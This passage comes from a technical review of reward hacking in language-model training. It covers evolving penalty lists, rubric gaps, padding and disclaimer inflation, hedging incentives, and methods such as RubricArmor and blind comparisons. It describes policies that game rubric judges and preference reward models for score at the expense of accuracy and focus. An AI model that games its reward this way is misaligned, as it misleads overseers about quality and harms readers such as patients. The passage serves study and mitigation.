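Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the search for new failures. Their method, Dynalize, corrects a preference reward model of the kind used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It does not correct a full rubric, so its results apply to rubric training only by analogy. At training step $t$, a response $y$ receives the reward

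$$R_t(y)=S(y)-0.5\,N_t(y)$$

where $S(y)$ is the reward model's score and $N_t(y)$ is the number of penalties on the current list whose behaviour a judge finds in the response.

Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reviews 32 responses from the previous batch, two from each of 16 groups. It receives their scores and whether each response is above or below its group's average. It looks for flaws in the above-average responses because training is making those responses more probable. Training already discourages the flaws of low-scoring responses.

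A proposed penalty has to meet several conditions:

- It describes a flaw that makes the response worse for its reader and that the reward model appears to reward.
- A judge can detect the flaw in a single response, without comparing it with others.
- The description is narrow enough that a normal, good response would not trigger it.
- The flaw appears in responses from at least two groups.

The reviewer may also propose nothing, and its instructions state that an empty list is better than a penalty on a real strength.

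A second pass then rejects any proposal that describes the same behaviour as an active penalty in other words, or a broader or narrower version of it. Without this check, three descriptions of one flaw would subtract 1.5 points instead of 0.5. Each review adds at most one penalty, and a penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it. A smaller model judges every response against the whole list in one pass.

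The duplicate check seems to have missed some overlaps. Over the counselling run, the list gained five penalties for explaining too much psychology or too much of the reasoning behind a technique. A reply that explains at length why a breathing exercise works could plausibly trigger several of them. Some of the five may never have been active at the same time, since the check covers only penalties still on the list.

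Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on counselling conversations, and another copy on short stories. They tested the counselling policies on MindEval, where a judge scores conversations with simulated patients on a scale from 1 to 6, and the story policies on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which has a 100-point scale. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 150 to 200.

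| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward kept rising after the benchmark scores had started to fall. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Opening with "Okay" also spread in the run with penalties, until the list included a penalty that covered it. This opening is harmless in a single reply and becomes a fault only when the policy uses it everywhere, so a person writing a rubric for one prompt would have little reason to forbid it.

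GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and scored the benchmarks, which could have favoured the penalised policies. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rescore the counselling conversations. The penalised policies' late advantage was 0.46 points with one and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.45 originally, so the result doesn't depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge.

The experiments don't include a run with a fixed list of penalties written before training, so they can't show that finding errors works better than predicting them. Part of the gain may come from shorter responses, since many of the discovered penalties target wordiness and the policies trained on the reward model alone wrote longer responses. The experiments also don't include a run with a simple length penalty, which would help test this.

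A further experiment suggests that lists of known errors go out of date. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the preferred reply triggered none of the discovered penalties and the other reply triggered at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model. The next policy exploited that model too, mostly through behaviours that weren't on the first list. Someone who had read every output of one run might therefore still fail to predict the errors of the next, at least when the reward has changed in between.

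### What penalties may discourage

A policy can avoid a penalty by correcting the error or by leaving out the content in which the error might occur. Suppose a correct dose earns $u$ points, a wrong one costs $n$ points, and leaving out the dose does neither. If the policy gets the dose right with probability $q$, including it raises the expected reward only when

$$q>\frac{n}{u+n}$$

With the weights from RaR's training runs, 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.9 for a pitfall, stating the dose raises the expected reward only if the policy is more than 47% likely to be right. If the penalty is four times the credit, this threshold rises to 80%, and a policy that is right three times out of four would learn to leave the dose out. Under a veto, the threshold also depends on the rest of the response. If the response has already earned 9 points, trying for one more raises the expected reward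 only if the policy is more than 90% likely to be right.

Leaving out the dose may be best when a wrong one could kill the patient. But a large enough penalty also gives the policy an incentive to leave out useful advice with milder risks. The policy might also learn to hedge. For instance, a judge looking for a response that "recommends the full dose" may not flag one that mentions that some patients need it. Refusing to answer avoids every penalty for false or harmful statements but forfeits the positive points.

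None of these studies trained otherwise matched policies with and without penalties and then measured hedging, refusal or the omission of risky but useful content, so the evidence on these side effects is indirect.

RubricHub's HealthBench score could have dropped partly because responses left content out, since HealthBench rewards coverage. Li and colleagues suspect noisy judging, but they don't compare the length or content of the two policies' responses, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

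The Dynalize runs provide some suggestive evidence about penalizing hedging. Two of the counselling penalties target it, one for disclaimers before an observation and one for heavily qualified questions. They were meant to reduce habits that the reward model had apparently encouraged. Such penalties could also discourage justified caution, because a counsellor may have good reason to offer an interpretation tentatively. The average scores showed no visible harm. Late in training, the policy with penalties scored higher than the one without on all five parts of MindEval, including clinical accuracy (3.73 against 3.54) and ethical conduct (4.32 against 3.98).

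Very short answers did appear in the run with the retrained reward model. The second penalty that Dynalize added in that run was for replies such as "Night.", which end a conversation without acknowledging what the person has shared. The retraining data may have caused this. Most of the original penalties describe ways of saying too much, so a reward model trained to give higher scores to replies without those faults could have learned to give higher scores to very short replies. Baldo and colleagues don't test this explanation.

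Developers could detect some of these effects by recording the positive points and the penalties separately during training. If both fall together, the policy is probably avoiding errors by leaving out useful content. Hedging is harder to detect this way, because a lenient judge may still award the positive points to a hedged answer.

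## Errors that no criterion names

A penalty item covers only an error that someone has anticipated, and most errors are not anticipated. A handful of criteria can list the facts that a good answer to the bicarbonate question should contain, but not all the ways to spoil that answer. A response could give the right dose with the right warning and still invent a drug interaction, misstate the normal pH of blood, or put six paragraphs on kidney function before the dose. None of the seven criteria covers these faults, so the response could get full marks.

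A catch-all criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers every factual error, but it is about as broad as a criterion can be. The judge has to find every claim in the response and check each one from its own knowledge, whereas to grade "recommends about 150 mEq" it only has to look for one figure that the criterion supplies. The advice to write atomic criteria therefore works for required content but not for errors, because nobody can write an atomic criterion for every possible error.

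A yes-or-no verdict on a catch-all criterion also penalizes only the first error. Suppose each claim in a response has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A response with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no false statement, and one with 40 claims has a 13% chance. Doubling the number of claims lowers the expected score by 0.23 of the criterion's weight. If the 20 extra claims meet three more criteria of the same weight, the longer response scores much higher on average. The catch-all would need about 13 times the weight of an ordinary criterion to cancel that gain. A separate deduction for each false claim would grow with the number of errors, but it needs a judge that can count them.

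### What optimization does to omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the problem. In its model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and a person values all of them, so the person's utility $U(s)$ increases in each. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also increases in each attribute. At this limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. An agent receives a proxy objective that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes and keeps raising that objective as far as it can.

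Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources for an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

This is not necessarily a disaster, because the omitted attributes might matter little. The second theorem shows that it becomes one if, for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that any change, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

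Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility it adds per unit of resource it uses:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the resources needed for an extra unit never fall towards zero.

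Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy objective includes only the first two. Suppose no attribute can go below zero and the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, where utility is 16. Shifting resources to the first two raises utility to 20, when all four equal 5. Further optimization lowers it to 14.1, when the first two reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, so it doesn't show when utility starts to fall.

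For a rubric that mostly lists required content, coverage corresponds to the model's named attributes, and focus and accuracy correspond to the omitted ones. The model fits this case only loosely. Coverage competes with focus for the reader's attention, but the trade-off between coverage and accuracy is weaker, because an answer can become more complete without becoming less accurate. Most rubrics also give accuracy some weight. Training stops after a few hundred steps, well short of the limit that the theorems describe, and a cap on response length limits how bad an answer can get. The model gives reason to expect early gains and later losses on whatever the rubric leaves out, but it doesn't predict how large they will be.

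### The same judges with and without the rubric

The second half of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looks for such losses in a trained policy. The Scale AI team compared the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical policy it had trained using the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three frontier models judged each pair with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

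The shares are similar, at 86% and 82%, among the 432 prompts on which neither verdict was a tie. On 304 of those prompts, the panel chose the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it, and on eight it did the opposite. Since the same three models judged both ways, an inability to apply the rubric can't explain the reversal.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

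| Rating | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness, the quality that a list of required content measures most directly, clearly improved. The overall rating fell in all four of the team's main runs. In medicine it fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one, and in science by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. A stronger judge prevents much of this decline, but not all of it. The science policy trained with the strong judge came closest to parity with its starting model, yet it won only 37.6% of their rubric-free comparisons.

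The "rubric-free" judges still had some guidance. Their prompt defines five of the qualities in the table and includes instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, count false claims, and score a response that lists many items with several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers. The blind comparisons in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a different prompt, which also penalised unnecessary length. The two judges in that study agreed on the direction of the difference in medicine but disagreed widely on its size. Neither study had clinicians compare the answers, and each of the Scale AI runs used a single seed.

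### What the training criteria rewarded

To explain the reversal, the Scale AI team looked at which kinds of criteria the policy had learned to meet. The table gives each kind's share of the total weight and how often the policy met criteria of that kind before and after training. It leaves out a small unclassified remainder.

| Category | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
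| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **Absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains nothing incorrect | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

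Nearly all of the 13.5-point gain in the rubric score came from presence-based criteria. Among these criteria, the policy improved most on safety disclaimers, which it can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine. It improved least on style, where it already scored well, and on specific facts, which carry half the weight and are harder to learn.

After training, responses met the criteria about containing nothing incorrect slightly more often, although the same judges rated factual correctness lower when they worked without the rubric. The category is small, so this may be noise. A judge working through 30 items may instead check such a broad criterion less carefully than a judge told to count false claims.

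HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, and the reversal was weaker there. The rubric-free panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of decided prompts. The team considers the weaker reversal consistent with the better balance. The balance could explain why judges using the HealthBench rubrics favoured the trained policy less often, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them. Something about the prompts more likely explains the smaller fall.

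### Longer answers and more false claims

The policy's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. The Scale AI team extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training and found that the total number of claims rose, as did the number of incorrect ones.

Comparing prompts with one another would hide any link between rubric score and errors, since a hard prompt tends to produce both a low score and many mistakes. The team therefore subtracted each prompt's own average from every measurement and correlated what was left:

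| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | +0.525 | −0.005 |
| Number of claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

The last row affects how to interpret the fall in factual correctness. As the policy met more presence-based criteria, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. The policy seems to have made more claims at roughly the same level of reliability. The rubric-free scale for factual correctness counts errors (one or two for a score of 5, three or four for a score of 3), so a longer answer scores lower even if each sentence is as reliable as before. This still harms a patient who acts on a false claim, but it is a different problem from the policy becoming less truthful,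 and shortening the answers might undo a good part of it.

These correlations don't show that presence-based criteria cause long answers. The adjustment removes differences between prompts but not changes over training, so any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. Subtracting each checkpoint's average as well would be a stricter test. The team presents the link as correlational.

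A causal test would require changing the rubrics and training again. The team's rubrics had no penalty items, so the runs can't show what penalties would have done. The paper lists reweighting and targeted negative criteria as next steps. Earlier results from Gunjal and colleagues and from Li and colleagues give some reason to doubt that adding model-written penalties would be enough.

### Omission or aggregation

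*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal and attributes it to the weighted sum. Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving the whole list one overall score recovered about two fifths. Since neither change altered the wording of the criteria, omissions from the rubric can't be the only cause. But more than half of the loss remained in both cases, so aggregation doesn't fully explain it either.

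Changing the aggregation also changes what the judge can take into account, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. A judge that gives one overall score can lower it for a harmful statement that no criterion covers, but a judge that returns separate verdicts on 30 criteria has nowhere to record that statement. This appears to happen in practice. When the ProRubric team added the needless high-risk test to answers, the summed reward barely changed but the overall score fell by 4.5 points. Some of what whole-list scoring recovers may therefore come from penalising unnamed errors. Regrouping is cleaner evidence for aggregation, because the same edit lowered the regrouped score by only 1.4 points, which is close to the noise level.

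The general quality criterion that the team added raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the plain sum and by 7.4 under whole-list scoring. The gain was nearly as large with the aggregation already fixed, which is rough evidence that omission and aggregation are mostly separate causes whose remedies add up. Together the two remedies recovered 18 of the 28 lost points, though the new criterion's overlap with the appropriateness test probably inflates its share.

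### Adding criteria during training

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study what happens when a person can replace the agent's objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the agent might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on a named one, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The result improves if everything the agent takes from the omitted attributes goes to the named ones. An objective made up of the attributes with the highest current sensitivity then raises utility, as long as the state stays close to where it started. The person has to choose a new set of attributes before the state moves too far.

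For rubrics, this suggests writing criteria for whatever matters most given how the policy behaves now, and revising them before the policy has changed much. The policy can change quickly. In the ProRubric runs, most of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps, so a revision at step 200 would have been late.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria in this way in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. During training, a language model compares responses from the current policy with those from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. They report improvements of up to 8% over training on fixed rubrics, on general benchmarks and held-out expert questions. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to a model that searches for sources and writes long reports. Its rubrics change with the policy, so they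 can include facts the policy has just found and faults it has begun to show. The 8-billion-parameter model did better than earlier open models for this task, but a comparison between whole systems can't show how much the changing rubrics contributed.

Like the evolving penalties of Baldo and colleagues, both methods address errors that have actually appeared. However, if the current policy and the reference policy both give the same false fact, comparing their responses produces no new criterion because they don't differ on it. The model that writes the criteria also has to detect an error before it can name it, so it may miss a subtle medical mistake just as a judge does.

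### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find gaps in a rubric before training begins. In one of their examples, a response to a question about the capital of France names Paris but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

Their method, RubricArmor, alternates between attacking a rubric and repairing it. An attacking model writes a response that should pass every criterion despite a deliberate defect. The attack counts only if the judge gives the response full marks and a separate model confirms that the defect is present and substantially lowers the response's quality. A repairing model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted if the defective response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model agrees that the revision keeps the other valid criteria.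 The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs with a known better answer. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. In reduced versions of the method, accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that passed the rubric but had no deliberate defect. So asking a model to criticise its own rubric in the abstract adds little, and a concrete bad answer that gets full marks is much more useful.

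The repaired rubrics were barely longer. On JudgeBench the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most repairs must have closed gaps by rewording or replacing existing criteria.

They also trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 chatbot prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style, but its leads over the best alternative were only 0.1 to 1.6 points. The experiment is also a weak test of protection against reward hacking, because the unrepaired rubrics did little damage. Policies trained on them still did better than the untrained models on almost every measure. This fits the ProRubric team's finding that general dialogue suffers less than medicine. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect.

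The Paris example also shows the limit of repairing one defect at a time. A new criterion on the continent catches that response but not one that says the city has 50 million inhabitants. Seven rounds can cover the most obvious errors for a prompt, but a policy in training writes thousands of responses and has far more chances to produce an error that no criterion covers. Every step of the loop also depends on language models, which can make the rubric worse if they report a defect by mistake.

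### Adjusting for length

Of the errors that no criterion names, padding is the only one a program can measure without a judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that evaluations of frontier models on HealthBench now penalise longer answers, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card and *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates models on real clinicians' chats.

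The effect of such an adjustment depends on its rate. On HealthBench prompts, the Scale AI policy's score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 while its average answer grew by 1,377 characters. A deduction of 0.07 per 1,000 characters would cancel the gain, and half that rate would halve it. Choosing a rate therefore means judging how much a reader's time is worth, so reports should state the rate next to the score.

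The same length adjustment could be added to the training reward. With 30 equally weighted criteria, meeting one more is worth 0.033. If that takes 100 tokens, a deduction of 0.033 per 100 tokens removes the incentive. But the deduction is the same for a third reminder to see a doctor as for the warning about overcorrection, if they are the same length. It also doesn't discourage short, false answers.

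A mild penalty may have no effect. ProRubric already applied a length penalty to every policy it trained on rubric rewards. Responses over 4,096 tokens lost reward in proportion to the excess, up to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. The average answer under the plain sum was long, but it probably had around 3,000 tokens and so did not incur the penalty.

Controlling for length is more clearly useful when comparing policies. When both policies answered again with a limit of 2,048 tokens, a blind judge preferred ProRubric's answers to the plain-sum policy's in 83% of decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science. Differences in length therefore don't explain ProRubric's advantage.

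### Checking quality without the rubric

A developer can also leave the rubric alone and regularly test the policy by some other standard. The test has to be independent of the rubric, which rules out some otherwise attractive measures. The Scale AI team proposes one called the self-internalization gap. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure is how much less probable the same policy finds those responses when the rubric is absent:

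$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big(\ell^{\text{prompt}}-\ell^{\text{cond}}\big)$$

Here $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token without and with the rubric. As the gap closes, the policy behaves more as if it had read the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, the measure correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. It needs no judge, and it can reveal when a policy has started to exploit a weak one. But a policy that follows an incomplete rubric would also score well, so the measure can't detect errors the rubric doesn't name.

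Blind comparison with the untrained model can reveal errors that no criterion names. Three judges reading 500 pairs in both orders make 3,000 calls per checkpoint, which is little compared with the judging that training needs. Such a check would have revealed a problem in all four Scale AI runs, since the trained policies fell behind the untrained model on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. The result would not have shown which criterion to add, although reading the lost pairs might have.

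But the choice of judge can decide the outcome. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's policy to the untrained model in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. An overall preference can also hide the fault a developer is looking for. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro strongly preferred the answers of the policy trained on summed criteria. When it graded those same answers on redundancy alone, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. Completeness had outweighed redundancy in the judge's overall preference, much as easy points outweigh essential ones in a weighted sum. Separate ratings, like those in the Scale AI comparison, make this visible.

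Including a general quality check in the reward discourages the policy from committing faults that no criterion names, but the policy can also exploit the check. The ProRubric team tested its added criterion by editing answers. The judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and 56% after a harmless paraphrase. Adding extra rubric terms raised the failure rate to 82%, and inserting a mildly inappropriate recommendation raised it to 81%. Deleting the answer's key sentence raised it only to 57%. The criterion is thus sensitive to added material, whether harmful or merely superfluous, but barely sensitive to the loss of the main advice. Criteria that check whether specific content is present have roughly the opposite strengths, which is a reason to use the two together.
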